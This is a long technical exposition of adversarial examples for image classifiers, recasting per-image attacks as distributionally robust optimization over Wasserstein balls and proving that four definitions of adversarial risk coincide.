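# Adversarial perturbations of image classifiers as distributional robustness: defending against a set of pushed-forward distributions

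## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean to push a distribution forward?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters on labelled examples. Someone who knows a network can make it mislabel an image, often with high confidence, by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example.

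People usually describe the attack as finding the small change to a single image that does the most damage. An attacker who can do this to one image can do it to all of them, so the classifier then receives images from a different distribution than the one it trained on. We can therefore also describe the attacker as a rule that moves every image a little and so turns one probability distribution into another. The defender wants a classifier that does well on every distribution such a rule can produce. Optimization theorists studied problems of this form long before anyone discovered adversarial examples for neural networks.

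Some notation makes both descriptions precise. An image x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, running from 0 for the darkest to 1 for the brightest. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so there x holds 3,072 numbers. The image has a correct label y, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the network does on that image. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. If pairs (x, y) come from a distribution P, the expected loss is the average

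E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

and ordinary training looks for a θ that makes it small, using the average over a training sample as a stand-in. With a cruder loss, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is just the error rate. Images that P almost never produces contribute almost nothing to this average. A network can therefore have an excellent expected loss and still behave absurdly on inputs right next to ordinary photographs.

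### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs by searching for them. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the shortest change r, in ordinary Euclidean length, that makes the network label x + r as l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a large network. They minimised a substitute,

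c·‖r‖ + ℓ(θ; x + r, l),

which trades the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label, and they adjusted the weight c until the change just succeeded. The minimiser was L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine that follows gradients, in a version that respects the limits on pixel values.

The changes were tiny. For AlexNet, then a leading network for large photographs, the typical change per pixel value was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. For MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, it was about 0.06, or about 15 steps.

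Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues showed this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training a network on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the digits perturbed to fool the first, modestly more than the 2.4% it misclassified under random noise of about the same size. When they stretched the same perturbations to a typical change of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while noise of that size produced only 2.7%. The two networks shared no training images, so the direction of the perturbations must have exploited something that both had learned from the digits in general. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this transfer as well as for their existence.

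### Many small changes in one direction

An early guess was that deep networks are wildly non-linear, with pockets of strange behaviour between the training points. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite. Consider a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, and decides by whether the total is positive. The attacker may change each of the n values by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every value whose weight is positive and lower every value whose weight is negative, by the full ε each time. If the weights have average size m, the total then moves by

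ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n.

With the same limit on each pixel, a perturbation can have a larger effect on an image with more pixels. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. If the weights have size 0.01, changing each value by one brightness step, 1/255, in the direction that increases the total raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In logistic regression, which turns such a total into a probability, that is enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%. On an MNIST digit, with 784 values and the same weights, the same change per pixel moves the total by only 0.03. Random changes do far less harm because they mostly cancel. If each of the photograph's 150,528 values goes up or down by one step at random, the total typically moves by about 0.015.

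Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers choose components that behave almost linearly, since these are easier to train. So they treated the loss as linear near the image and took the same kind of step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs one gradient, whereas the earlier search needed a whole optimization run.

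On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single-step attack raised the error of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger "maxout" network to 89.4%. The maxout network was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. These results are now mainly of historical interest. A change of 0.25 is large for a photograph, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was reasonable for MNIST because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. They also used adversarial training, which means training on perturbed digits, to cut the maxout network's error from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this against the same single-step attack. Attackers now take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, so the 17.9% is weak evidence of how that network would fare today.

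The linear argument has held up less well than the attack it inspired. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on piecewise linear networks, meaning networks that divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear on each. If linearity fully explained adversarial examples, an image and its perturbed version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction did. This rules out the strict form of the argument. The result is consistent with a looser form, since a function can bend many times along a path and still increase steadily, and the sum over pixels still shows why high dimension helps the attacker. But the looser form doesn't explain why networks put weight on such directions.

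### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced those weights to the data. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] is also positive. Some features could be useful without being robust, such as faint patterns that correlate with dogs even in images outside the training set, but that a slight change can erase or reverse. Ordinary training picks up both robust and non-robust features because both lower the loss.

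In their main experiment, they first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Then, for each training image, they picked a target class, perturbed the image by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 until the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the 50,000 resulting images look mislabeled; a picture of a dog, for example, has the label "frog". They trained a new network on this dataset alone and tested it on untouched images with their true labels. If the perturbations carried no information about the classes, the new network should have done no better than chance, which is 10%.

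The network reached 63.3% with randomly chosen targets and 43.7% with every class shifted to the next one in the list. The same kind of network scored 95.3% after training on the original data. The 43.7%, although lower, is stronger evidence that the network learned from the perturbations. With random targets, the perturbations might conceivably have added a trace of visible dog to the images labeled "dog". With shifted labels, the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer, so a network that learned from it would call every test dog a frog and score close to zero. The correct answers must therefore have come from the perturbations. On a simplified version of ImageNet, which has larger photographs and nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% after training on the original data.

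This view would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features causes errors in all of them.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect holds up. They also studied adversarial examples that work without fragile features, which Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged exist. They built perturbations that fooled one network but not others that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Networks trained on these images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, which is chance, because such perturbations exploit a quirk of one network and carry no information about the classes. How common they are depends on the budget, the most an attacker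 can change each pixel value. At a budget of 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network left the other networks' outputs nearly unchanged. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. The fragile-feature account therefore covers nearly all attacks on ordinary networks at the budgets most researchers use.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether fragile features should be called features at all. They trained networks on images that held only fragile features, using methods that learn without labels, such as filling in masked patches of a picture. In the worst case, these networks kept about 31% of the accuracy of networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on images that held only robust features kept at least 79%. They call the fragile features shortcuts, useful for learning from labels and for little else.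 The relabelling result still holds, because the classifiers under attack do learn from labels.

Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set of robust features only, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found that this robustness mostly vanishes under stronger attacks, which is more damaging than their other finding. Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 for a network of this kind, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Removing fragile features from the data is evidently no substitute for adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) proved that, for a small network on artificial data, adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the fragile ones, as the feature account predicts.

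More recent work studies the network's internal representations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start by observing that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts must then overlap, so an attacker can slightly change many unrelated ones and have their overlaps add up in the one that matters. This is Goodfellow's sum, taken over concepts. In toy models, more superposition made networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only through an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in similar small models that superposition is sufficient but not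 necessary for this vulnerability. As two networks' arrangements of concepts became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation instead. They estimated the dimension of the set of all inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a given CIFAR-10 class, and got about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural photographs of one class span roughly 10 or 20 dimensions. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space passes close to every image, so a picture of a dog is never far from something the network would classify as a truck. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but this correlation does not show which causes the other.

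These accounts are mostly compatible, and Gorton and Lewis are right that none is generally accepted. A defender does not need an accepted account as long as the attacker's allowed actions are defined exactly.

### How far may an image move?

The standard definition limits the attacker to a norm ball. For a given norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the ball around x is the set of all images x′ whose difference from x has size at most ε. The attacker may replace x with any image in this ball. The two most common norms are ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value, and ℓ2, which is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

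Salvatore and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker with this budget can change each value by up to eight, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image at once.

An ℓ2 budget permits different changes from an ℓ∞ budget. With the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from the relabelling experiment, the attacker can change every value by a little over two steps, or change a single value by half the range. The ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 excludes that single-value change, but it includes changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A network that withstands one of these attackers may not withstand the other, and a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

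### Moving the whole distribution

Now let the attacker act on every image. A transport map T is a function that sends each input x to its perturbed version T(x), and the attacker respects the budget if T(x) lies in the ball around x for every x. The label stays with the image, since a slightly altered dog is still a dog. If x comes from P, then T(x) comes from a new distribution, the pushforward of P by T, written T#P. The formal definition, which Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, give along with most of those below, reads

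T#P(A) = P(T⁻¹(A)).

In words, the new probability of a region A is the old probability of all the points that T sends into A.

For example, let P put probability 1/3 on each of the points 0, 1 and 4, and let T send both 0 and 1 to 0.5, and 4 to 3. Then T#P puts probability 2/3 on 0.5 and 1/3 on 3.

How far apart are the old and new distributions? The answer depends on which bit of probability travels where, and a coupling is a plan that says so. Formally, a coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x by itself has distribution P and x′ by itself has distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance takes the cheapest plan:

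W_p(P, Q) = (inf over couplings of E[d(x, x′)^p])^(1/p),

where d is the distance between two points. For p = 1 this is the least possible average distance. As p grows, the longest journeys count for more and more, and in the limit only the longest matters: W∞(P, Q) is the smallest number δ for which some plan moves no probability farther than δ.

In the example, the plan that follows T moves the three points by 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Any other plan is worse. Sending 1 to 3 and 4 to 0.5, for instance, gives journeys of 0.5, 2 and 3.5. So

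W_1 = (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and W∞ = 1.

The optimal plan can differ from the one the attacker carried out. Suppose a map swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 4 alone. Two points have each moved by one unit, but the distribution is unchanged, so both distances are zero. If 0 and 1 have the same label, zero is the right distance, because the classifier receives the same inputs as before. But if their labels differ, the swap could make the classifier mislabel both points, so Pydi and Jog give each label its own map and measure the distance within each label.

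A coupling can also split the probability at one point between several destinations, whereas a map must send each point to a single place. For example, getting from T#P back to P requires sending half of the probability at 0.5 to 0 and the other half to 1, which a coupling can do but a map cannot. An attacker who may use any coupling within the budget therefore has slightly more freedom than one who must use a map, and it takes a proof to show when that extra freedom doesn't affect the loss.

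### Preparing for the worst distribution

The defender's side of the problem comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field and traces it to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how many papers a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand should stock. Many distributions share the same mean and variance, so Scarf chose the stock that does best under the least favourable of them.

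The general form has two ingredients. An ambiguity set 𝒫 collects the distributions that the decision-maker wants to be ready for, and the decision minimises the largest expected loss over that set:

min over θ of sup over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

This is distributionally robust optimization, or DRO. If 𝒫 contains only P, DRO reduces to ordinary training. Classical robust optimization is the opposite extreme. It ignores probabilities and guards against the single worst outcome, which Kuhn and colleagues note can be too cautious to be practical. If an attacker can change each image by at most ε, a natural ambiguity set is the W∞ ball, which contains all distributions that can be reached from P without moving any probability farther than ε.

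The three points show what the DRO objective adds to ordinary training. Suppose 0 and 1 are labeled "minus" and 4 is labeled "plus", and the classifier answers "plus" whenever x exceeds a threshold θ. Thresholds of 1.2 and 2.5 both classify all three points correctly, so ordinary training does not favor either. Now suppose the ambiguity set is the W∞ ball of radius 0.5, with labels fixed. If the threshold is 1.2, the attacker can move the point at 1 to 1.5, which raises the error to 1/3. If it is 2.5, the attacker can move the points at 1 and 4 only as far as 1.5 and 3.5, so the error stays at zero. The DRO objective therefore favors 2.5 over 1.2, and the worst-case error is zero for every threshold from 1.5 up to, but not including, 3.5.

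The result depends on the set of distributions the defender guards against. Suppose the defender instead limits the average movement to 0.5, which is a condition on W_1. The attacker can then leave the points at 0 and 1 in place and use all the allowed movement to shift the point at 4 by 1.5, to the threshold of 2.5. The classifier outputs "minus" there, so the error is 1/3 again.

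## Why is attacking every image the same as choosing a worst distribution?

Against any given classifier, an attacker who perturbs images one at a time can reach the same expected loss as one who may pick any distribution in the W∞ ball.

This is easiest to see for the weighted-sum classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, here with a constant b added to w·x. Let the labels be y = +1 and y = −1, let the loss fall as y(w·x + b) rises, and ignore the limits on pixel values. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation of an image with label y is

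T_y(x) = x − y·ε·sign(w).

The shift is the same for every image with a given label, so the attack moves the whole distribution of positive images along one vector and the whole distribution of negative images along the opposite vector. Attacking each image separately produces these two shifted distributions, and no other distributions within the budget do more damage. In a neural network, the worst direction varies between images, so a general proof has to choose a destination for each one.

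### Four definitions of adversarial risk

The adversarial risk of a classifier is its expected loss when the attacker does as much damage as the budget allows. Pydi and Jog compare several published definitions, four of which apply to any loss. Here B(x) is the ball of radius ε around x, π_y is the probability of label y, and P_y is the distribution of images with that label.

The expected supremum treats each image separately:

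R_sup(θ) = E_(x,y)∼P [ sup over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(θ; x′, y) ].

The supremum is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed anywhere in the ball. It is the maximum if some image in the ball has that loss.

An attacker who uses transport maps chooses one map T_y for each label, with T_y(x) in B(x) for almost every x:

R_map(θ) = sup over maps of E_(x,y)∼P [ ℓ(θ; T_y(x), y) ].

The attacker needs a separate map for each label because the same image can occur with two labels. Suppose a smudged digit is a 4 half the time and a 9 half the time. A single map sends every copy to the same image, so if the classifier labels that image 4 or 9, it is right about half the copies. With two maps, the attacker can send the 4s to an image classified as a 9 and the 9s to an image classified as a 4, if both images lie within the budget.

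The attacker may also randomise. A Markov kernel κ_y assigns to each image x a probability distribution over destinations in B(x), and the attacker draws x′ from it:

R_rand(θ) = sup over kernels of E[ ℓ(θ; x′, y) ], with x′ drawn from κ_y(·|x).

The last definition does not mention individual images. The attacker replaces each P_y by a distribution Q_y in the W∞ ball around it:

R_ball(θ) = sup over Q_y with W∞(P_y, Q_y) ≤ ε of Σ_y π_y E_x′∼Q_y [ ℓ(θ; x′, y) ].

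All four give the same answer in the earlier example of the points 0, 1 and 4, with a threshold of 1.2 and ε = 0.5. Only the point at 1 can cross the threshold, so the expected supremum of the error is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. A map that sends 1 to 1.4 and leaves the other points alone also gives 1/3. A random attack that moves the point at 1 only half the time gives 1/6, so the best random attack moves it every time and gives 1/3. In the W∞ ball, the attacker can replace the distribution of the "minus" points, 0 and 1, with one that has half its probability at 0 and half at 1.4, and the error is again 1/3.

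### Why no attacker can beat the expected supremum

Three of the comparisons follow almost directly from the definitions, and together they give

R_map ≤ R_rand ≤ R_ball ≤ R_sup.

A map is a kernel that puts all its probability on one destination, so an attacker who may randomise can also use any map. Therefore R_map ≤ R_rand.

Let κ_y be any kernel that respects the budget. If we draw x from P_y and then x′ from κ_y(·|x), their joint distribution is a coupling that moves no probability farther than ε, so the distribution of x′ lies in the W∞ ball. This proves R_rand ≤ R_ball.

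For the last inequality, take any Q_y in the W∞ ball. The distance W∞ is an infimum over couplings, and a proof needs a coupling that actually attains it. One always exists, by a theorem that Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, cites for the same purpose. There is therefore a coupling of P_y and Q_y in which x and x′ lie within ε of each other with probability 1. For every such pair,

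ℓ(θ; x′, y) ≤ sup over z in B(x) of ℓ(θ; z, y),

because x′ is one of the candidates for z. Averaging over the coupling gives the expected loss under Q_y on the left and the expected supremum for label y on the right. Averaging over the labels then proves R_ball ≤ R_sup.

### Choosing a worst point for every image

If maps can reach the expected supremum, or come arbitrarily close to it, then R_sup ≤ R_map and all four values are equal.

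The equivalence is easy to show for a finite training sample and a continuous loss. For each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, pick a point xᵢ′ in B(xᵢ) where the loss is largest, and let T send xᵢ to xᵢ′. The average loss at the new points equals the average of the per-image maxima. The new points, each with probability 1/n, form a distribution in the W∞ ball around the training sample.

If P is a continuous distribution, the attacker must choose a destination T(x) for every possible image x. The pushforward T#P gives a set A the probability P(T⁻¹(A)), so it exists only if P assigns a probability to T⁻¹(A) for every measurable set A. A map T with this property is called measurable. If the attacker picks a worst point separately for each x, with no rule linking the choices, T may not be measurable.

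For a continuous loss, the following explicit rule avoids the problem. For a fixed label y, let f(x) be the loss ℓ(θ; x, y) and let f_ε(x) be its supremum over B(x).

1. List perturbations v₁, v₂, v₃, … of size at most ε that come arbitrarily close to every permitted perturbation. Vectors with rational entries will do.
2. Choose a small tolerance δ > 0.
3. Send x to x + v_k, where k is the first number in the list for which f(x + v_k) ≥ f_ε(x) − δ.

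Because f is continuous, some perturbation in the list always comes within δ of the supremum. The rule divides the space of images into countably many pieces and shifts each piece by a single vector. Comparisons between countably many continuous functions define each piece, so the pieces are measurable, and so is the resulting map T. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker clips x + v_k to that range, which never increases its distance from x.

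The rest of the proof uses the basic property of a pushforward. Drawing x from P_y and evaluating the loss at T(x) is the same as drawing x′ directly from T#P_y:

E_x∼P_y [ f(T(x)) ] = E_x′∼T#P_y [ f(x′) ].

By the choice of T, the left side is at least E[f_ε(x)] − δ. The pairs (x, T(x)) form a coupling with no journey longer than ε, so T#P_y lies in the W∞ ball. Doing this for every label gives

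R_sup − δ ≤ R_map ≤ R_rand ≤ R_ball ≤ R_sup.

Since δ can be arbitrarily small, all four risks are equal for every θ. A defender who minimises one therefore minimises the others too.

Pydi and Jog prove the result for much less regular losses. In place of the explicit list they use a measurable selection theorem from Bertsekas and Shreve's textbook on stochastic optimal control, which guarantees a measurable choice of nearly worst points. Their theorem has two conditions:

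- If the loss is upper semi-analytic in x, then R_sup = R_ball. This class includes every Borel function, and so practically every function that anyone can write down.
- If the loss is upper semi-continuous in x, all four risks are equal. An upper semi-continuous function may jump up at a point but not down. More exactly, its value at a point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point.

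The proof shows slightly more than the theorem states. The nearly worst points already define a map within the budget, so all four values also agree under the weaker condition. Upper semi-continuity ensures that some map reaches the supremum, because an upper semi-continuous function has a maximum on every closed ball in a finite-dimensional space.

Without it, there may be no worst map or worst distribution. For example, let P be a point mass at 0, let ε = 1, and let the loss equal x′ for 0 ≤ x′ < 1 and 0 everywhere else. The supremum of the loss over the ball is 1, and an attacker can get as close to it as they like by moving the point towards 1. All four risks therefore equal 1, but no point in the ball has a loss of 1, and neither does any average.

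The loss of an ordinary neural network is continuous in the image, so it meets both conditions. The error rate jumps between 0 and 1, so it is not continuous. Pydi and Jog show that, for two classes, a worst map still exists whenever the region that the classifier assigns to each class is a Borel set. Because the loss can take only two values, any point whose loss is within 1/2 of the supremum must attain it.

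### When the expected supremum has no value

The expected supremum can also fail to exist, even for a Borel loss. Probability theory cannot consistently assign a probability to every set of points in a continuous space, so it usually starts from the Borel sets, which can be built from balls by countably many unions, intersections and complements. An uncountable union of balls may not be a Borel set.

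Such unions arise as soon as an attacker enters. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" on a region A and "cat" everywhere else. The attacker can turn a picture of a cat into an apparent dog exactly when it lies within ε of some point of A. The set of vulnerable cat pictures is therefore the Minkowski expansion

A^⊕ε = the union of the balls B(a) over all points a in A,

and the error under attack is

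π_cat·P_cat(A^⊕ε) + π_dog·P_dog((Aᶜ)^⊕ε),

where Aᶜ is the region that the classifier calls "cat". A general loss leads to the same sets: the images whose worst-case loss exceeds a number t form the Minkowski expansion of the set where the ordinary loss exceeds t.

Pydi and Jog adapt a known construction to show that A^⊕ε need not be a Borel set even when A is. It starts from a strange fact about the plane: some Borel sets S in a square of side 2ε have a shadow on the horizontal axis that is not Borel. Bend the square into half of a cylinder of radius ε, by sending (x₁, x₂) to

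(x₁, x₂, √(ε² − x₂²)),

and let A be the bent copy of S, which is still a Borel set. Every point of the half-cylinder is at distance exactly ε from the point (x₁, 0, 0) on the cylinder's axis and farther from every other point of the axis. A point (t, 0, 0) therefore belongs to A^⊕ε exactly when t lies in the shadow of S. The expansion meets the axis in a set that is not Borel, so the expansion cannot be Borel either.

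We can fix this problem by assigning probabilities to more sets. Shadows and Minkowski expansions of Borel sets are analytic, meaning they are continuous images of Borel sets. Analytic sets are universally measurable, which means that any probability distribution assigns them a probability once we also give probability zero to every subset of a probability-zero set. The expected supremum then exists for every upper semi-analytic loss.

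A simpler repair in the literature replaces A^⊕ε with the set of all points whose distance to A is at most ε, which is always closed and therefore Borel. But this can let the attacker exceed the budget. Suppose A is the interval from 0 to 1 without the point 0, and ε = 1. The distance from −1 to A, defined as an infimum, is 1, but every point of A is more than 1 away from −1. The closed version therefore counts −1 as vulnerable even though it is outside the Minkowski expansion. The difference matters only if the data put positive probability on such borderline points. Pydi and Jog prove that these points have zero volume in Euclidean space, so the two versions give the same error whenever the data have a density.

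Measurability is a problem only for the theory. In experiments, a CIFAR-10 image stored with 256 levels per value can take only finitely many forms, so every set of these images has a probability. Theorems about continuous distributions can fail without the technical conditions, and Pydi and Jog report that ignoring them has led to incorrect proofs in some earlier work.

### A larger set with the same worst loss

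The W∞ ball can contain distributions that are not pushforwards, even though the two risks are equal. Let P be a point mass at 0 and let ε = 1. A map T sends all the probability to the single point T(0), so it can produce only point masses between −1 and 1. The W∞ ball contains every distribution on [−1, 1], including the uniform distribution and a fair coin flip between −1 and 1, because a coupling can spread the probability at 0 over the interval without moving any of it farther than 1.

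These extra distributions don't help the attacker, because the expected loss is an average, and an average of several losses never exceeds the largest of them. The attacker can always do at least as well by sending all the probability to the worst destination. For example, if the loss is x′², the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] has an expected loss of 1/3, whereas a point mass at 1 has a loss of 1. The coin flip between −1 and 1 also has an expected loss of 1, so the ball can contain worst distributions that no map produces.

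This argument holds only if the classifier stays fixed while the attacker compares distributions. If the attacker commits to a distribution first and the defender then picks a classifier, the damage is no longer a simple average over destinations, and randomising can help the attacker.

The argument also depends on limiting the distance that every part of the probability moves. Suppose instead that only the average distance is limited, to 1/2, and that the loss is 1 for x′ ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. A map must send the whole point mass at 0 to a single point, which can be no farther away than 1/2, so the loss stays at 0. A coupling can leave half the probability at 0 and move the other half to 1, which gives an average distance of 1/2 and an expected loss of 1/2.

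### Keeping the labels fixed

So far each label has had its own ball. An equivalent approach puts images and labels together and defines a single distance between labelled images. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, give the usual choice for Euclidean perturbations:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖₂ if y = y′, and +∞ if y ≠ y′.

The transport objective is then infinite for any coupling that changes a label with positive probability. A distribution lies within ε of P in this distance exactly when it has the same proportion of each label as P and each label's images have moved by at most ε.

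Without such a cost, the attacker could leave every image alone and change all the labels, and even a perfect classifier would get everything wrong. For the W∞ ball, any cost above ε would prevent this, because no part of the probability may move at a cost greater than ε. If the limit is instead on the average cost, a finite cost still allows some relabeling. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and changing a label costs 5, the attacker can relabel a tenth of the data. An infinite cost rules out relabeling under both kinds of limit.

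Keeping the label fixed also determines what counts as an error. Suppose the true label is "plus" for every x above 0 and "minus" otherwise, and the classifier follows this rule exactly. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move a "plus" point from 0.1 to −0.1, where the classifier answers "minus". All four definitions above count this as an error because the point keeps its original label. *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (Pydi, 2022), a thesis that extends the comparison, includes an alternative definition by Gourdeau and colleagues that uses the true label at the new location. Under that definition, the classifier's answer is correct and its adversarial risk is zero for every budget.

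The original-label definition suits photographs and small budgets, but it becomes less suitable as the budget grows and perturbations begin to change what an image shows. The choice of definition affects what the resulting number means, but not the equality between per-image attacks and the W∞ ball. The proof works for any sufficiently regular function of x′, including a loss that uses the true label at x′.

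### Earlier versions of the result

The connection between worst cases and worst distributions predates work on neural networks. In the simplest case, a loss f(u) depends on one uncertain quantity u in a set U. The largest loss over U equals the largest expected loss over all distributions on U, because an average cannot exceed the supremum and every point mass is an allowed distribution. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *A Distributional Interpretation of Robust Optimization*, showed that a solution to any robust optimization problem also solves a distributionally robust one, even with several uncertain parameters. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) had already credited them with the equivalence.

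The same three researchers had studied attacks on training data in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose training minimises the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), plus a penalty on the size of w. They proved that, when no linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, the penalty has the same effect as letting an attacker disturb the training points by a total of at most c. The worst sum of hinge losses is then the ordinary sum plus c·‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over disturbances δ of size 1.

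They preferred this shared limit to the "box" sets of earlier work, which limited each point separately. They considered boxes too conservative because all the points could suffer their worst disturbance at once. The per-image budget in research on adversarial examples is such a box. Their objection makes sense if the disturbances are noise, which is unlikely to hit every point in the worst way. It is weaker against an attacker who can prepare each image separately.

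Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, stated the result for adversarial training of neural networks. They proved that for every p from 1 to ∞,

R_sup(θ) ≤ sup over Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

with equality when p = ∞. Their proof sends each image to a worst point in its ball and observes that if no image moves farther than ε, the average movement cannot exceed ε either. They do not discuss whether the map is measurable, which is the gap that Pydi and Jog's work fills. Pydi credits Tu and colleagues with a similar observation.

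Staib and Jegelka also tested how the two kinds of attack compare as p grows. They trained networks on MNIST against attackers limited to a distance of 0.1 in W₂, W₃, W₄ or W₇, and recorded how far each training image moved. As p increased, the distances clustered more tightly around 0.1, and the networks' errors under attack approached those of a network trained with the fast gradient sign method. This fits the theorem, in which the two kinds of attack coincide at p = ∞.

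Staib and Jegelka also found that when the test attack limited each image separately and took many small steps, the most robust network was one trained against that same attack, rather than one trained against the supposedly stronger W₂ attacker. They suggest that their W₂ training may have stopped short of the best solution, or may have traded higher loss on ordinary perturbations for protection against larger ones. Both explanations are consistent with the inequality, which guarantees only that a network's per-image risk is no higher than its own W₂ risk, so minimising the W₂ risk need not produce the lowest per-image risk.

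### What the equality leaves unsolved

For a fixed ε, finding the worst distribution in the W∞ ball is no easier than finding the worst perturbation of each image. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this means solving 50,000 separate maximisation problems, each over a ball in 3,072 dimensions. For a linear classifier, each problem has a simple solution, the shift by ε·sign(w) given at the start of this section. For a neural network, the loss can have many local maxima inside the ball, and writing the problem in terms of distributions does not remove them.

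The usual theory of optimal transport doesn't provide a simpler method either. Its main tool, Kantorovich duality, replaces the search for an optimal coupling with a different optimization problem that is often easier. Pydi points out that this tool applies to distances defined by an average over the coupling, whereas W∞ depends only on the greatest distance that any mass moves.

If a per-image attack doesn't find the maximum loss, the distribution it produces is therefore not the worst one either. Suppose an attack raises the average training loss to 2.0, but the average of the per-image maxima is 2.3. The perturbed images then form a distribution inside the W∞ ball whose expected loss is 0.3 below the worst case. A network trained on those images is trained on an easier distribution than the worst one in the ball.

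## Which distributions should the defender prepare for?

The W∞ ball is only one possible ambiguity set. A defender might choose a smaller set that is easier to search, or one that allows changes a small pixel budget excludes, such as rotation. Some widely used sets contain no adversarial examples.

### Reweighting the images already in the data

Much of the DRO literature compares two distributions by how often they produce each example. Let r(x, y) be the probability (or density) of (x, y) under Q divided by its probability under P. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

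D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r(x, y))].

Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. The ambiguity set contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ. The attacker therefore picks a weight r for each example, with an average weight of 1, to maximize E_P[r(x, y)·ℓ(θ; x, y)].

These weights exist only if Q gives zero probability to everything that P never produces. If P is a training sample, the attacker can make some images more common and others rarer, but can't change the images themselves. In the earlier example of the points 0, 1 and 4, thresholds of 1.2 and 2.5 both classify every point correctly, so no reweighting produces an error. An f-divergence ball therefore gives no reason to prefer 2.5, although 2.5 is safer when an attacker can move the points.

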